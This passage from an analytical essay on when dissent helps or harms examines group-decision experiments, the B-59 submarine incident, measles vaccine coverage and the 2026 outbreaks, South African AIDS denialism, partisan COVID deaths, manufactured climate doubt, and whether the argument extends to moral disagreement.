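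This is good evidence that an incorrect dissenter can be useful, as Mill thought, but the effect is uncertain. The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and wouldn't have been if one more of the groups that agreed had chosen correctly. Nearly three quarters of the groups that disagreed but had no supporter of the best candidate still chose wrongly. In an earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues set out to improve on, groups with two opposing factions did no better than groups that agreed (12% against 24%).

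The last row of the table shows that when everyone had all the information, they overwhelmingly agreed from the start and were right. The groups that agreed on an inferior candidate failed because each member drew the same conclusion from incomplete facts, and their agreement gave them no reason to look for the rest.

Later research also suggests that sharing information matters more than disagreement itself. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report that a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found a correlation of 0.56 between the quality of a group's decision and how much of their unshared information its members pooled. In an experiment they describe, 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they didn't know what the others preferred, compared with 28% when they did, even when one of those preferences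 was correct. Groups that discussed the facts before saying whom they preferred were right 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that stated their preferences first. A dissenter who says only "I prefer someone else" may therefore add little.

Nicholson and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need a dissenter, asking groups to imagine that their decision had turned out badly and to explain why. In a hiring task, this improved both the exchange of information and the decision. A group also has to combine what disagreement reveals. *Group-level integrative complexity*, by Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, reports an experiment with 12 groups of four students in each condition. It found that dissent widened the range of perspectives a group considered, while stopping to recap the discussion step by step helped members integrate them.

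### Conflict in real teams

In workplaces, the evidence is less favourable to dissent. Researchers distinguish *task conflict*, which is disagreement about the work, from *relationship conflict*, which is personal friction. A 2003 meta-analysis found that teams with more task conflict tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.23, although many had expected it to improve performance. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) added more than 80 newer studies and found a correlation close to zero. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun) updated the analysis again and found that teams with more task conflict did tend to perform worse.

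These averages conceal large differences. De Wit and colleagues found a more positive relationship in top management teams, in studies that measured financial results or the quality of decisions, and where disagreement about the work was less likely to come with personal friction. The correlations also don't establish cause, since a team may argue because its project is failing. Still, the workplace studies cover colleagues who have to carry out a decision together after quarrelling over it. The pilot experiment left this out, because its students met only once, to make one choice.

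### What became of groupthink

The best-known theory about the dangers of agreement in small groups is *groupthink*. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in the 1970s that members of close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop examining their options. One of his main examples was the decision by President Kennedy and his advisers to approve the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

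The idea spread well beyond foreign policy. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* reports that writers have applied it to European leaders' appeasement of Nazi Germany, to journalists who follow one another's stories, and to alleged political bias among social psychologists. It also says careful studies of the historical decisions found pressure to conform.

But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that research on groupthink has mostly relied on ratings that people make after the event. Someone who knows a decision failed and believes good groups argue may conclude from the record that the group argued too little. Such studies can show that better decisions go with more dissent, but they can hardly show that dissent made the decisions better.

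The pilot experiment avoids this problem, and it supports part of what Janis claimed. Groups that agreed from the start discussed less and nearly always chose badly. They did so without the strong loyalty that Janis emphasised, since they were students whom the experimenters had just put together. They failed because they saw no reason to go on talking. An experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, which Nicholson and colleagues describe, more directly supports the idea that the desire for agreement does harm. Groups with a norm of critical thinking did better on a hidden profile than groups with a norm of consensus. Janis's theory is therefore more convincing as a warning about agreeing too early than as an explanation of particular historical disasters.

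### The veto on submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced near Cuba to charge its batteries. American ships and planes had been hunting it, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using the torpedo against them. In popular retellings, three officers had to agree to a launch, two were in favour, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, saved the world by refusing.

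The recollections of the people involved are less clear-cut. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes the account of Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board. Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting that they would attack: "We will die, but we will sink them all." He said Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

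The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, gives a different account, based partly on an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade. In this version, B-59 had already surfaced when American planes flew just above it with searchlights on and fired their cannons nearby. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, who was still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

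Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he didn't mention his own part in it and said only that the captain could have dived and then believed he was at war. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of an order to assemble the torpedo controversial. The accounts conflict over when Savitsky lost his temper and how close he came to firing, and neither Orlov's nor Ketov's describes a vote. Arkhipov may not have needed a formal veto. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov changed the captain's mind by noticing something the captain had missed, and a blocked stairway gave him time to do it.

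There were four such submarines, each with a nuclear torpedo, and any of them might have started a nuclear exchange. A second officer's consent could prevent a mistake on one submarine, but the most alarmed crew in the brigade could still decide for everyone. Suppose each captain independently had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to fire. The chance that at least one would do so is 34%. If each also needed the agreement of a second officer who independently made the same mistake 10% of the time, the chance would fall to 4%. But officers on the same submarine see the same searchlights and hear the same explosions, so if one is wrongly alarmed, the other is likely to be too.

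## What persistent disagreement about facts costs

Persistent factual disagreement is lasting disagreement about a matter of fact on which good evidence is available. Measles vaccination shows how it can do damage. Each family can decide whether to vaccinate its children, but the vaccine protects a whole community only if nearly everyone has it. Unvaccinated children would escape any unsuspected harm from the vaccine, but a minority large enough to be a useful hedge against that harm would also be large enough to destroy the community's protection.

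### A benefit that needs nearly everyone

Suppose one person with measles infects 15 others in a population where nobody is immune, which is in the middle of the usual estimates of 12 to 18. Suppose also that the vaccine fully protects 97% of the people who have it and does nothing for the other 3%. If a fraction c of the population has the vaccine, each case leads on average to

15(1 − 0.97c)

new cases. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below one, so c has to be above (1 − 1/15)/0.97, or about 96%.

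The table shows what happens if one infected person arrives in a town of 10,000 where everyone mixes freely and nobody takes precautions. Even when each case leads to more than one other, some outbreaks die out early by chance. The last column gives the size of those that don't.

| Share vaccinated | New cases per case | Total cases in the town |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.9 | about 9 |
| 95% | 1.2 | about 220 |
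| 92.4% | 1.6 | about 640 |
| 90% | 1.9 | about 980 |

Real outbreaks are usually smaller, because patients stay at home and their neighbours hurry to get vaccinated. But the last few percent of coverage matter most, unlike in Kitcher's example, where the hundredth chemist to use X-rays added almost nothing. When coverage falls from 97% to 90%, 700 more people go without the vaccine and the town has about 970 more cases, so each extra refusal leads to more than one illness on average. At 90% coverage, about 210 of the patients had the vaccine but are among the 3% it doesn't protect.

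Self-interest also affects vaccination differently from research. Kitcher's prize-seekers left the crowded method because crowding lowered their chance of winning, and this usefully spread them across methods. A parent whose neighbours have all vaccinated their children has little to fear from measles, so even a slight doubt about the vaccine can be enough to stop them vaccinating. The same incentive to do what others aren't doing then lowers coverage below the level that kept everyone safe.

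The threshold leaves room for about 4% of people to go without the vaccine. Some of them are babies too young for it and people with certain medical conditions, so there is little room for dissenters. A society can learn whether a vaccine is dangerous without a lasting minority who refuse it. Researchers can give some volunteers a placebo, compare countries that introduced the vaccine at different times, and keep looking for rare side effects.

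### Measles in late 2026

The United States had confirmed 6,943 measles cases in 2026 by 3 December, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's notice *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026). This was the highest annual total since 1991 and about three times the 2,289 cases of 2025. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) adds that 775 patients had gone to hospital and 12 people had died, compared with three deaths in 2025. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or of unknown vaccination status.

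A country has eliminated measles if no chain of transmission within it lasts 12 months. The United States had held this status since 2000. On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), a regional office of the World Health Organization, announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their elimination status. A commission had found that the same lineage of the virus had circulated continuously for at least a year in each country, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

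When Canada lost its measles-elimination status, a year before the United States, Mexico and Bolivia did, the Americas as a whole lost theirs too. PAHO officials quoted in 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) say Canada has since stopped the outbreak responsible. From January to mid-November 2026, the region had 58,213 confirmed measles cases and 82 deaths.

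Europe has had similar losses. In January 2026, the World Health Organization announced that lasting measles transmission had returned to Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Spain, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan, based on cases from 2024 (Euronews, 2026). Another 12 countries in the organisation's European region, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, already had endemic measles at the start of that year, according to Denmark's Statens Serum Institut (2026).

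Falling vaccination among American kindergartners helps to explain the outbreaks. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) reports that the share with both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26. Health authorities aim for at least 95%. By the formula above, that would be enough if each case infected at most about 12.7 people in an unprotected population.

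The national average also combines very different state rates. In Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026), coverage ranges from 98.9% in West Virginia to 75.2% in Idaho. If each state's whole population had the same coverage as its kindergartners, each case would lead to 0.6 others in West Virginia and about four in Idaho. Unvaccinated people also tend to live near each other. One outbreak that began in April 2026, largely in a single close-knit community, had reached 24 states by December.

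### Disbelief and poor access

People go without vaccines for different reasons, and only some of them dispute the facts. In the United States, disbelief is probably one of the reasons. The share of kindergartners with a non-medical exemption from at least one vaccine rose from 1.9% in 2020–21 to 4.0% in 2025–26, while medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20. Katrine Wallace, an epidemiologist who studies misinformation, says in *US loses measles elimination status* (2026) that false claims about vaccines have helped to erode coverage.

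However, exemptions can't account for all the missing vaccination records. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), updated in August 2026, counts about 280,000 kindergartners without a record of both MMR doses, and only about 155,000 with an exemption from any vaccine. So at least 125,000 children had neither a record of both doses nor an exemption. Some may have had the vaccine and lost the paperwork, while others may have had trouble getting to a doctor.

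A parent can accept that the measles vaccine is safe and still object to a government requiring it, so an exemption isn't proof of disbelief. In January 2026, Ralph Abraham, then the CDC's principal deputy director, called the US losing its elimination status the "cost of doing business" and emphasised personal freedom, according to CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026). Someone who agrees with Abraham may share his critics' beliefs about measles but care more about liberty.

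In much of the world, poor access matters more than disagreement about vaccines. According to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026), 84% of children had a first dose of measles vaccine in 2025 and 77% had a second. More than half of the children who had received no vaccines lived in fragile or conflict-affected places, which have about a third of the world's children. Another 7.3 million had a first dose against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis but dropped out before their measles dose, so their parents were evidently willing to accept at least one vaccine.

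Missed vaccinations count as a cost of factual disagreement only when they come from disbelief, and nobody has separated those precisely from the rest. Sudan raised its coverage with the first measles dose by 22 percentage points in one year, during a war, because more families could reach a clinic. So many parents are unlikely to have changed their minds that quickly. In richer countries, UNICEF attributes gaps in coverage to shifting political commitment and structural problems as well as growing hesitancy.

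Some people who refuse vaccination later change their minds. MMR uptake rose by 55% during New Mexico's response to a 99-case measles outbreak in 2025 (CIDRAP, *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak*, 2026). The rise probably reflects easier access to the vaccine as well as fear of the disease. But people who wait for an outbreak before getting vaccinated have already helped cause it.

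### A government that doubted HIV treatment

In 1999, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa announced that AZT, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies, was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. One source of his doubts was a newspaper article that repeated the arguments of American AIDS denialists. Its author was a magistrate with no medical training, according to *A socio-political history of South Africa’s National Health Insurance*.

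In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many lives were lost because of this policy between 2000 and 2005. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the difference between the share of patients who could feasibly have been treated and the share who were. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died. Chigwedere and colleagues thought the country could have been treating 50% of those in need by then, but it was treating 23%. The difference of 27 percentage points gives an estimate of 86,400 lives lost that year.

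The researchers estimated that about 334,300 lives were lost over the six years. That amounts to 2.2 million years of life, assuming treatment would have given each patient another 6.7 years on average. They also estimated that about 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government didn't offer their mothers nevirapine, a cheap drug that its manufacturer had offered to donate. Those infections led to the loss of another 1.6 million years of life.

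The result depends heavily on how fast South Africa could have expanded treatment, which nobody can observe. If it could have reached only 40% of patients by 2005, the estimate falls to 226,800 lives. If it could have reached 70%, as neighbouring Namibia did, the estimate rises to 503,300. Botswana reached 85%, but its population is far smaller, and its programme may be harder to run in a country of nearly 50 million people. The calculation also attributes the whole shortfall to the government's decisions, although even an enthusiastic government would have had to find nurses and clinics.

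Chigwedere and colleagues reply that money was not the main obstacle. The government restricted the use of the free nevirapine, and in 2002 it obstructed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal. Some of their assumptions also lower the estimate. For instance, they counted only patients who died in those years, not those who were still alive but needed treatment. The policy was a disaster even if the lowest figure in the range is correct.

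Another estimate is based on a comparison within South Africa. The Western Cape defied national policy and provided the drugs. The economist Nicoli Nattrass estimated that doing the same in the rest of the country could have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007, according to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, a page on a campaign website. Her total for deaths is close to the earlier estimate partly by coincidence, because the two cover different periods. The Western Cape was also richer than most provinces, so the others might not have kept up with it.

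This case is evidence both for and against dissent. Mbeki rejected the view of nearly all HIV researchers, and *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* notes that his advisory panel included Peter Duesberg, the best-known scientist to deny that HIV causes AIDS. But within South Africa, Mbeki's view was official policy, and the people who opposed it were dissenters. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed the Durban Declaration, which stated that HIV causes AIDS, and *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker* describes how the government dismissed it. Disagreement with the president's view also led activists in the Treatment Action Campaign to take the health minister to the Constitutional Court, which in 2002 ordered the government to make nevirapine available.

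The same episode includes a harmful dissent and a valuable one, and power accounts for much of the difference in harm. Duesberg had argued since the 1980s that HIV does not cause AIDS, without depriving a whole country of treatment. His view became so dangerous once a government that controlled the drug supply in public hospitals took it seriously. The Western Cape spread the risk, much as a plateau nest does, because it could act differently from the national government and show what happened.

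Duesberg's dissent also lasted long after it could have been useful. He objected that HIV failed Koch's postulates, the traditional tests for whether a microbe causes a disease. According to *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, animal experiments and accidental infections of laboratory workers then appeared to satisfy them, and researchers expected the denial to fade. Instead, it had a small revival in the early 2000s. A critic helps the other side by naming a test, but most of that benefit is lost if the critic ignores the result.

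### Party and COVID-19 deaths

Mbeki's government made one choice for most of the country. In the United States, most adults could choose whether to have a COVID-19 vaccine, and Republicans were more sceptical of it than Democrats. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (2023), Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz asked whether the two groups died at different rates.

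They linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. From the deaths in 2018 and 2019, they estimated how many people in each party, age group and county would die in a normal week. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded this estimate. Comparing each group with its own past accounts for the possibility that Republicans already had higher death rates before the pandemic.

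Through March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine, deaths were 19.4% above expected levels among Republicans and 18.8% above among Democrats. After adjusting for age and state, the Republican excess death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could be chance. From April to December, the unadjusted rates were 25.8% for Republicans and 18.1% for Democrats. After adjustment, the Republican rate was 7.7 points higher, with a 95% prediction interval from 6.0 to 9.3. This gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost disappeared in those with the highest rates.

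The timing suggests that vaccines contributed to the gap, but Wallace and colleagues didn't know who in their data had been vaccinated. Party membership could also reflect other differences, such as health insurance or underlying illness, that mattered more once the Delta variant arrived. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* found that ideology was already becoming a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s. The gap that Wallace and colleagues found was mostly in Ohio, and it reversed among people aged 65 to 74. Their study also left out independents, and its death records covered only about 84% of deaths nationally.

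The size of the gap is uncertain too. In an earlier version, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wallace and colleagues put it at 10.4 points after vaccines became available. Vaccination may not have been the only behaviour that differed. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that between October 2020 and February 2021, before most people could get a vaccine, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones. But a county can lean Republican while most of those who die in it are Democrats, which is why Wallace and colleagues preferred individual records.

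If vaccine doubts did cause most of the gap, this was a hedge that lost. Had the vaccines been dangerous, Republicans would have been the safer group, and the same comparison would have revealed the danger. But the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine had already provided a better test. It gave a placebo to about half of its roughly 43,000 participants, who were volunteers and could have the vaccine once it proved effective. By the spring of 2021, a large unvaccinated minority was a needlessly harmful way to find out whether vaccines worked.

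### Manufactured doubt about the climate

People who doubted vaccines mostly believed what they said, but *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes dissent that companies and their allies produced because it was useful to them. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look more uncertain than it was. Some of the scientists involved later helped cast doubt on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

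The Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies among others, argued in the 1990s that the role of greenhouse gases in warming was poorly understood. Its own technical advisers had told it in 1995 that the basic science was well established and undeniable. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

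Such a campaign can preserve the existing policy without winning the argument, because governments rarely take expensive action while the facts seem to be in dispute. It also does society little good. Du Toit developed continental drift as a rival theory that other geologists could test, whereas someone who only wants to prolong a debate has no reason to develop an alternative and good reason to switch objections whenever one fails.

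Delay makes climate targets harder to meet because carbon dioxide accumulates. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and the target is to emit no more than another 1,000 billion. If cuts start now, emissions have to fall by about 4% a year. If they start after ten years at the current level, only 600 billion tonnes are left, and emissions have to fall by 6.7% a year. After 20 years, they have to fall by 20% a year. If the world misses the target instead, ten years of emissions at the current level add almost 0.2°C of warming, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate in 2021.

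It is much harder to say how much of the actual delay came from manufactured doubt, but there is evidence that such doubt can change beliefs. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This raised participants' estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Estimates barely changed among participants who also saw a petition that appeared to show thousands of scientists disagreeing.

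But people also opposed climate policies for other reasons. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits. Some of those senators fully accepted the science. Countries where organised denial was weak have also been slow to cut emissions. There is no estimate for climate doubt comparable to the one for South Africa, because the world as a whole has no comparison case like the Western Cape.

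### Can anyone pick out harmful dissent?

*Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), by the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, proposed a test for telling useful dissent from dissent that only causes delay. They were concerned with harm to inquiry as well as to policy. Climate scientists had to spend time answering a stream of baseless objections, and personal attacks could make them afraid to study some topics or to defend their conclusions as firmly as the evidence justified.

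On their account, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if four conditions all hold. First, wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences. Second, the dissenting researchers violate established standards in their field. Third, they are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as needless regulation, and accept greater risks to the public instead. Fourth, the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

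The philosopher Torsten Wilholt gives the example of industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that can act like the hormone oestrogen. Some of these studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely. A false alarm would have cost the manufacturers money, while a missed danger would have harmed people who used the plastics.

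Biddle and Leuschner offer these as sufficient conditions, so dissent that doesn't meet them may still do harm. The conditions don't cover most of the harm from vaccine refusal or from Mbeki's policy. Parents who refuse the measles vaccine aren't protecting a producer, and their refusal reduces manufacturers' sales. The conditions work best for the climate and tobacco campaigns that inspired them.

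In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no test of this kind is reliable enough to use. Other writers have proposed looking for bad faith, lack of expertise or refusal to respond to criticism. But motives are hard to discover, and someone with bad motives may still have a good argument. Scientists disagree about standards too, and sometimes a dissenter is right to break them. The part of the test about risk requires deciding which consequences are severe and who should bear them, and people with different values will decide differently.

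De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that scientists could use such a test to dismiss critics as harmful dissenters, which may lead scientists to miss valid criticism and other critics to keep quiet. They would rather address the reasons people distrust science, such as conflicts of interest and misconduct. They add that policy disputes often depend on values, so silencing dissent about the facts might not settle them.

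South Africa's experience lends some support to their warning. Mbeki's health minister described antiretroviral drugs as a conspiracy by drug companies. A government that believed this could have applied Biddle and Leuschner's test to the activists who wanted the drugs, arguing that a toxic drug has severe consequences, that the companies profit while patients bear the risk, and that the trials were corrupt. It would have been wrong about the trials, but it would also have been judging whether the test was met.

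This objection is much stronger against silencing critics than against milder uses of the test. A journal editor has to decide which submissions deserve a reviewer's time, and a reporter has to decide how much space to give each side. If they refuse to use any criteria, they will favour whoever is loudest or best funded. Looking for violations that consistently favour a sponsor, as in the rat studies, seems reasonable here. A critic who is misjudged loses some attention but can publish elsewhere.

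### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases in this section with the search for the cause of ulcers, where dissent turned out to be valuable.

| Case | Evidence for the majority's view | Could people act separately? | Who bore most of the loss from the dissenters' choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial theory of ulcers, before 1982 | Mixed | Yes, researchers could test different theories | The few researchers who pursued it |
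| Measles vaccine | Very strong | Only a few percent could safely refuse | Refusers' children, babies and people whose vaccine failed |
| HIV treatment in South Africa | Very strong outside the government | In one province and some private clinics | Patients and newborn babies |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Strong by spring 2021 | Largely | The unvaccinated and people they infected |
| Climate change | Strong by the late 1990s | No, because everyone shares one atmosphere | Younger people and poorer countries |

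Dissent is worth more when the majority may well be wrong. The threshold (1 − p)/p implies that a society that is almost certainly right gains from splitting only if a wrong choice would destroy nearly everything. Measles vaccination provides a rough check. The fall in American coverage since 2019–20 leaves about 103,000 more children in each year's kindergarten intake without both doses on record. If none of them had been vaccinated, and the vaccine had a hidden flaw that would eventually kill one child in a thousand, the fall in coverage would spare about 103 children in each intake.

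Measles killed 12 people in the United States in 2026. If the fall in coverage caused half of those deaths, the hedge would be worth having only if the chance of the hidden flaw were above about 6%. People have used the MMR vaccine for more than 50 years, so the true chance must be far lower. If the flaw would kill only one child in 100,000, the hedge wouldn't be worth having even if the flaw were certain. These figures don't include people who were hospitalized, and the number of cases is still growing.

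A hedge is more valuable when the possible losses are severe, but only if people can choose separately. The Western Cape could treat its own patients whatever the government in Pretoria thought. But everyone shares one climate, so people who don't believe in climate change can't choose a separate one in case the majority is wrong. A few unvaccinated families can live safely, but only if most other people are vaccinated.

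It also matters who bears the losses from a mistake. A stubborn bettor in the prediction market loses her own money when she is wrong, so her influence shrinks. Coal companies that spread doubt about warming could profit from the delay, while most of the damage would fall on other people. When others bear the losses from dissenters' mistakes, being wrong gives the dissenters little reason to change their minds and may not reduce their influence.

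The strength of the evidence is the hardest of these conditions to judge, since Mbeki's officials would have said it was on their side. A society can avoid part of this problem by regulating what people do while leaving them free to disagree. California, Connecticut, Maine and New York don't allow non-medical exemptions from school vaccination requirements, but parents there can still argue that the requirements are a mistake. If one of them finds a real danger, other people can hear about it and check, and meanwhile nearly all schoolchildren are vaccinated. Requirements restrict parents' freedom and may increase distrust among people who already suspect the authorities, but combined with free debate, they let a society keep most of the protection against measles and most of what it could learn from its critics.

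## Whether the argument extends to moral disagreement

Parents who think the measles vaccine is dangerous are wrong about something researchers can measure. But people may know exactly how farmers treat pigs, or how many people their country imprisons, and still disagree about whether these practices are wrong. If everyone agreed on such a question, it would be less clear what mistake they could be making or what dissent would protect them from.

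Whether the argument extends to moral disagreement depends partly on whether there are moral truths. *Moral realists* think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes about them, and *anti-realists* deny this.

### How everyone could be wrong

If realists are right, a whole society can be sincerely and unanimously wrong. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that Western societies, especially the United States, probably are. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious wrongdoing on a large scale, comparable to harming a million people a year, for which many members of a society share responsibility.

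His first argument is that nearly every past society was guilty of such wrongs, and many of the people responsible thought they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Like us, they recognized the moral progress they had made without seeing how much more was needed.

Williams says his view of history is largely an impression, though examples are easy to find. If societies were independent and the first 100 had all gone badly wrong, the formula for the coin of unknown bias would give the next one a 1 in 102 chance of doing better. But societies inherit and copy one another's institutions, so 100 slave-owning societies didn't make 100 independent mistakes. Later societies can also learn from earlier ones.

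We also condemn past societies by our own standards, which may be unreliable. But unless most of those societies went badly wrong, we are badly wrong ourselves about matters as serious as slavery and torture.

Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about abortion, farm animals, prisons or our duties to the world's poor. Suppose that for each of 15 such issues, we are 95% confident that we aren't catastrophically wrong. If the issues are independent, the chance that we aren't catastrophically wrong about any of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

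The result depends heavily on these figures. With 99% confidence on each issue, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 54% to 14%. It also falls if the mistakes tend to occur together, for example because several of them depend on how much animals matter. But some possible mistakes exclude each other, which raises the chance. For example, a country can't punish the same crime both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. The argument is a good reason not to be confident that all our practices are acceptable, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

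Dividing people between different moral practices wouldn't protect a society in the way that dividing the nests protected the animals. Splitting the nests raised long-run growth because a group that lost everything could never recover, whereas harms to separate victims mostly add up. Suppose 100 towns are deciding whether to allow some practice. In each town that allows it, there is an 80% chance that it does one unit of good a year and a 20% chance that it does three units of harm, and the outcome is the same in every town. Allowing it everywhere does 20 units of good a year on average, while allowing it in half the towns does only 10. The split limits the worst harm to 150 units a year instead of 300, but it never does the most good on average.

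The split does much more good if the towns learn from it. Suppose comparing the two groups of towns reveals the truth after a year, and the towns would never discover it otherwise. Then over ten years the split does 730 units of good on average, compared with 200 if every town allows the practice throughout. So moral variety is useful mainly for finding and correcting mistakes, and only if people can recognise a moral mistake when they see its results.

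Williams's advice is consistent with this. He doubts that a society can hedge against each possible catastrophe separately, because many are opposites, such as fighting too many foreign wars and failing to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people find their mistakes sooner, and enough savings and flexibility to correct them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter.

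Williams also wants correct moral ideas to spread through the whole population, or at least to everyone involved in making decisions. His argument therefore supports transient diversity rather than lasting disagreement.

### What an error could be without moral truths

Williams addresses his argument to realists. On the simplest anti-realist view, one outcome is better than another for you if and only if you prefer it. On this view, a society whose members all had the same preferences couldn't be morally wrong by its own standards, although it might be wrong about how to get what it wanted.

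Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, also considers a less simple view, that what matters is what you would prefer after reflecting in some ideal way. This makes shared moral error possible again. Suppose all the parents in a village beat their children because their own parents did, and each would be horrified by this if they thought carefully about how being beaten had felt. They all approve of something they would reject on reflection. If one of them refused to continue, she might prompt the others to think about it.

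People can also follow a custom that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Gentlemen who fight duels may all privately hate duelling but believe that everyone else would despise them for refusing. In such a case, a dissenter only has to say what the others already think.

If moral realism is true, there is one right answer, and continued disagreement means that somebody is wrong. Anti-realism allows that people who start with different values may reflect carefully, make no mistakes and still disagree. Forethought gives the example of two people who both come to believe that only pleasure matters. They still have to decide which experiences are the most pleasant and how much each is worth, and anti-realists have little reason to expect them to agree. People who disagree in this way resemble the climate modellers who wanted their models for different purposes.

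For an anti-realist, full agreement about values might even be a sign that something other than reflection produced it. Forethought describes how the US government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, which the church had endorsed. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their present opinion may be correct, but the way they reached it is poor evidence that it is.

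### Experiments in living

Mill thought people could find out which ways of life are good by trying them. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he extended his case for different opinions to different ways of living. He wrote that diversity is a good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing every side of the truth, and he called for "experiments of living" that don't injure others.

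It is easier to see how an experiment could test a drug than how it could test a value. Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, finds an example of a value being tested in Mill's life. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory, which treats pleasure as the only thing good in itself and ranks pleasures only by their amount. At 20, Mill realised that he wouldn't be happy even if all the reforms he was working for came about, and he fell into a depression. He recovered partly by reading poetry, and concluded that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Anderson thinks that a theory of the good should help people understand themselves and get through crises like this, and that Bentham's theory didn't help Mill do either.

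This is a test, but a weak one. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal this kind of experiment is. Mill may have been depressed because he was overworked, and someone else might have thrived on Bentham's theory. Experiments with whole communities have a similar problem. In 1825, the manufacturer Robert Owen founded a cooperative community at New Harmony, Indiana, that collapsed within about two years. Its members could have blamed common ownership, bad management or the mix of people who had joined. The results would have been easier to interpret if there had been 20 such communities, each organized differently.

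Apart from variety, people need to be able to see the results, including those the organisers would rather hide. They also need to be free to leave. Mill disliked the Mormons' polygamy but wanted others to tolerate it, provided that dissatisfied members could leave. Departures are evidence too. If 100 people join a commune and the 40 who hate it leave, a visitor who questions only the remaining 60 will conclude that everyone likes living there. In a community that nobody can leave, a visitor may not even get honest answers.

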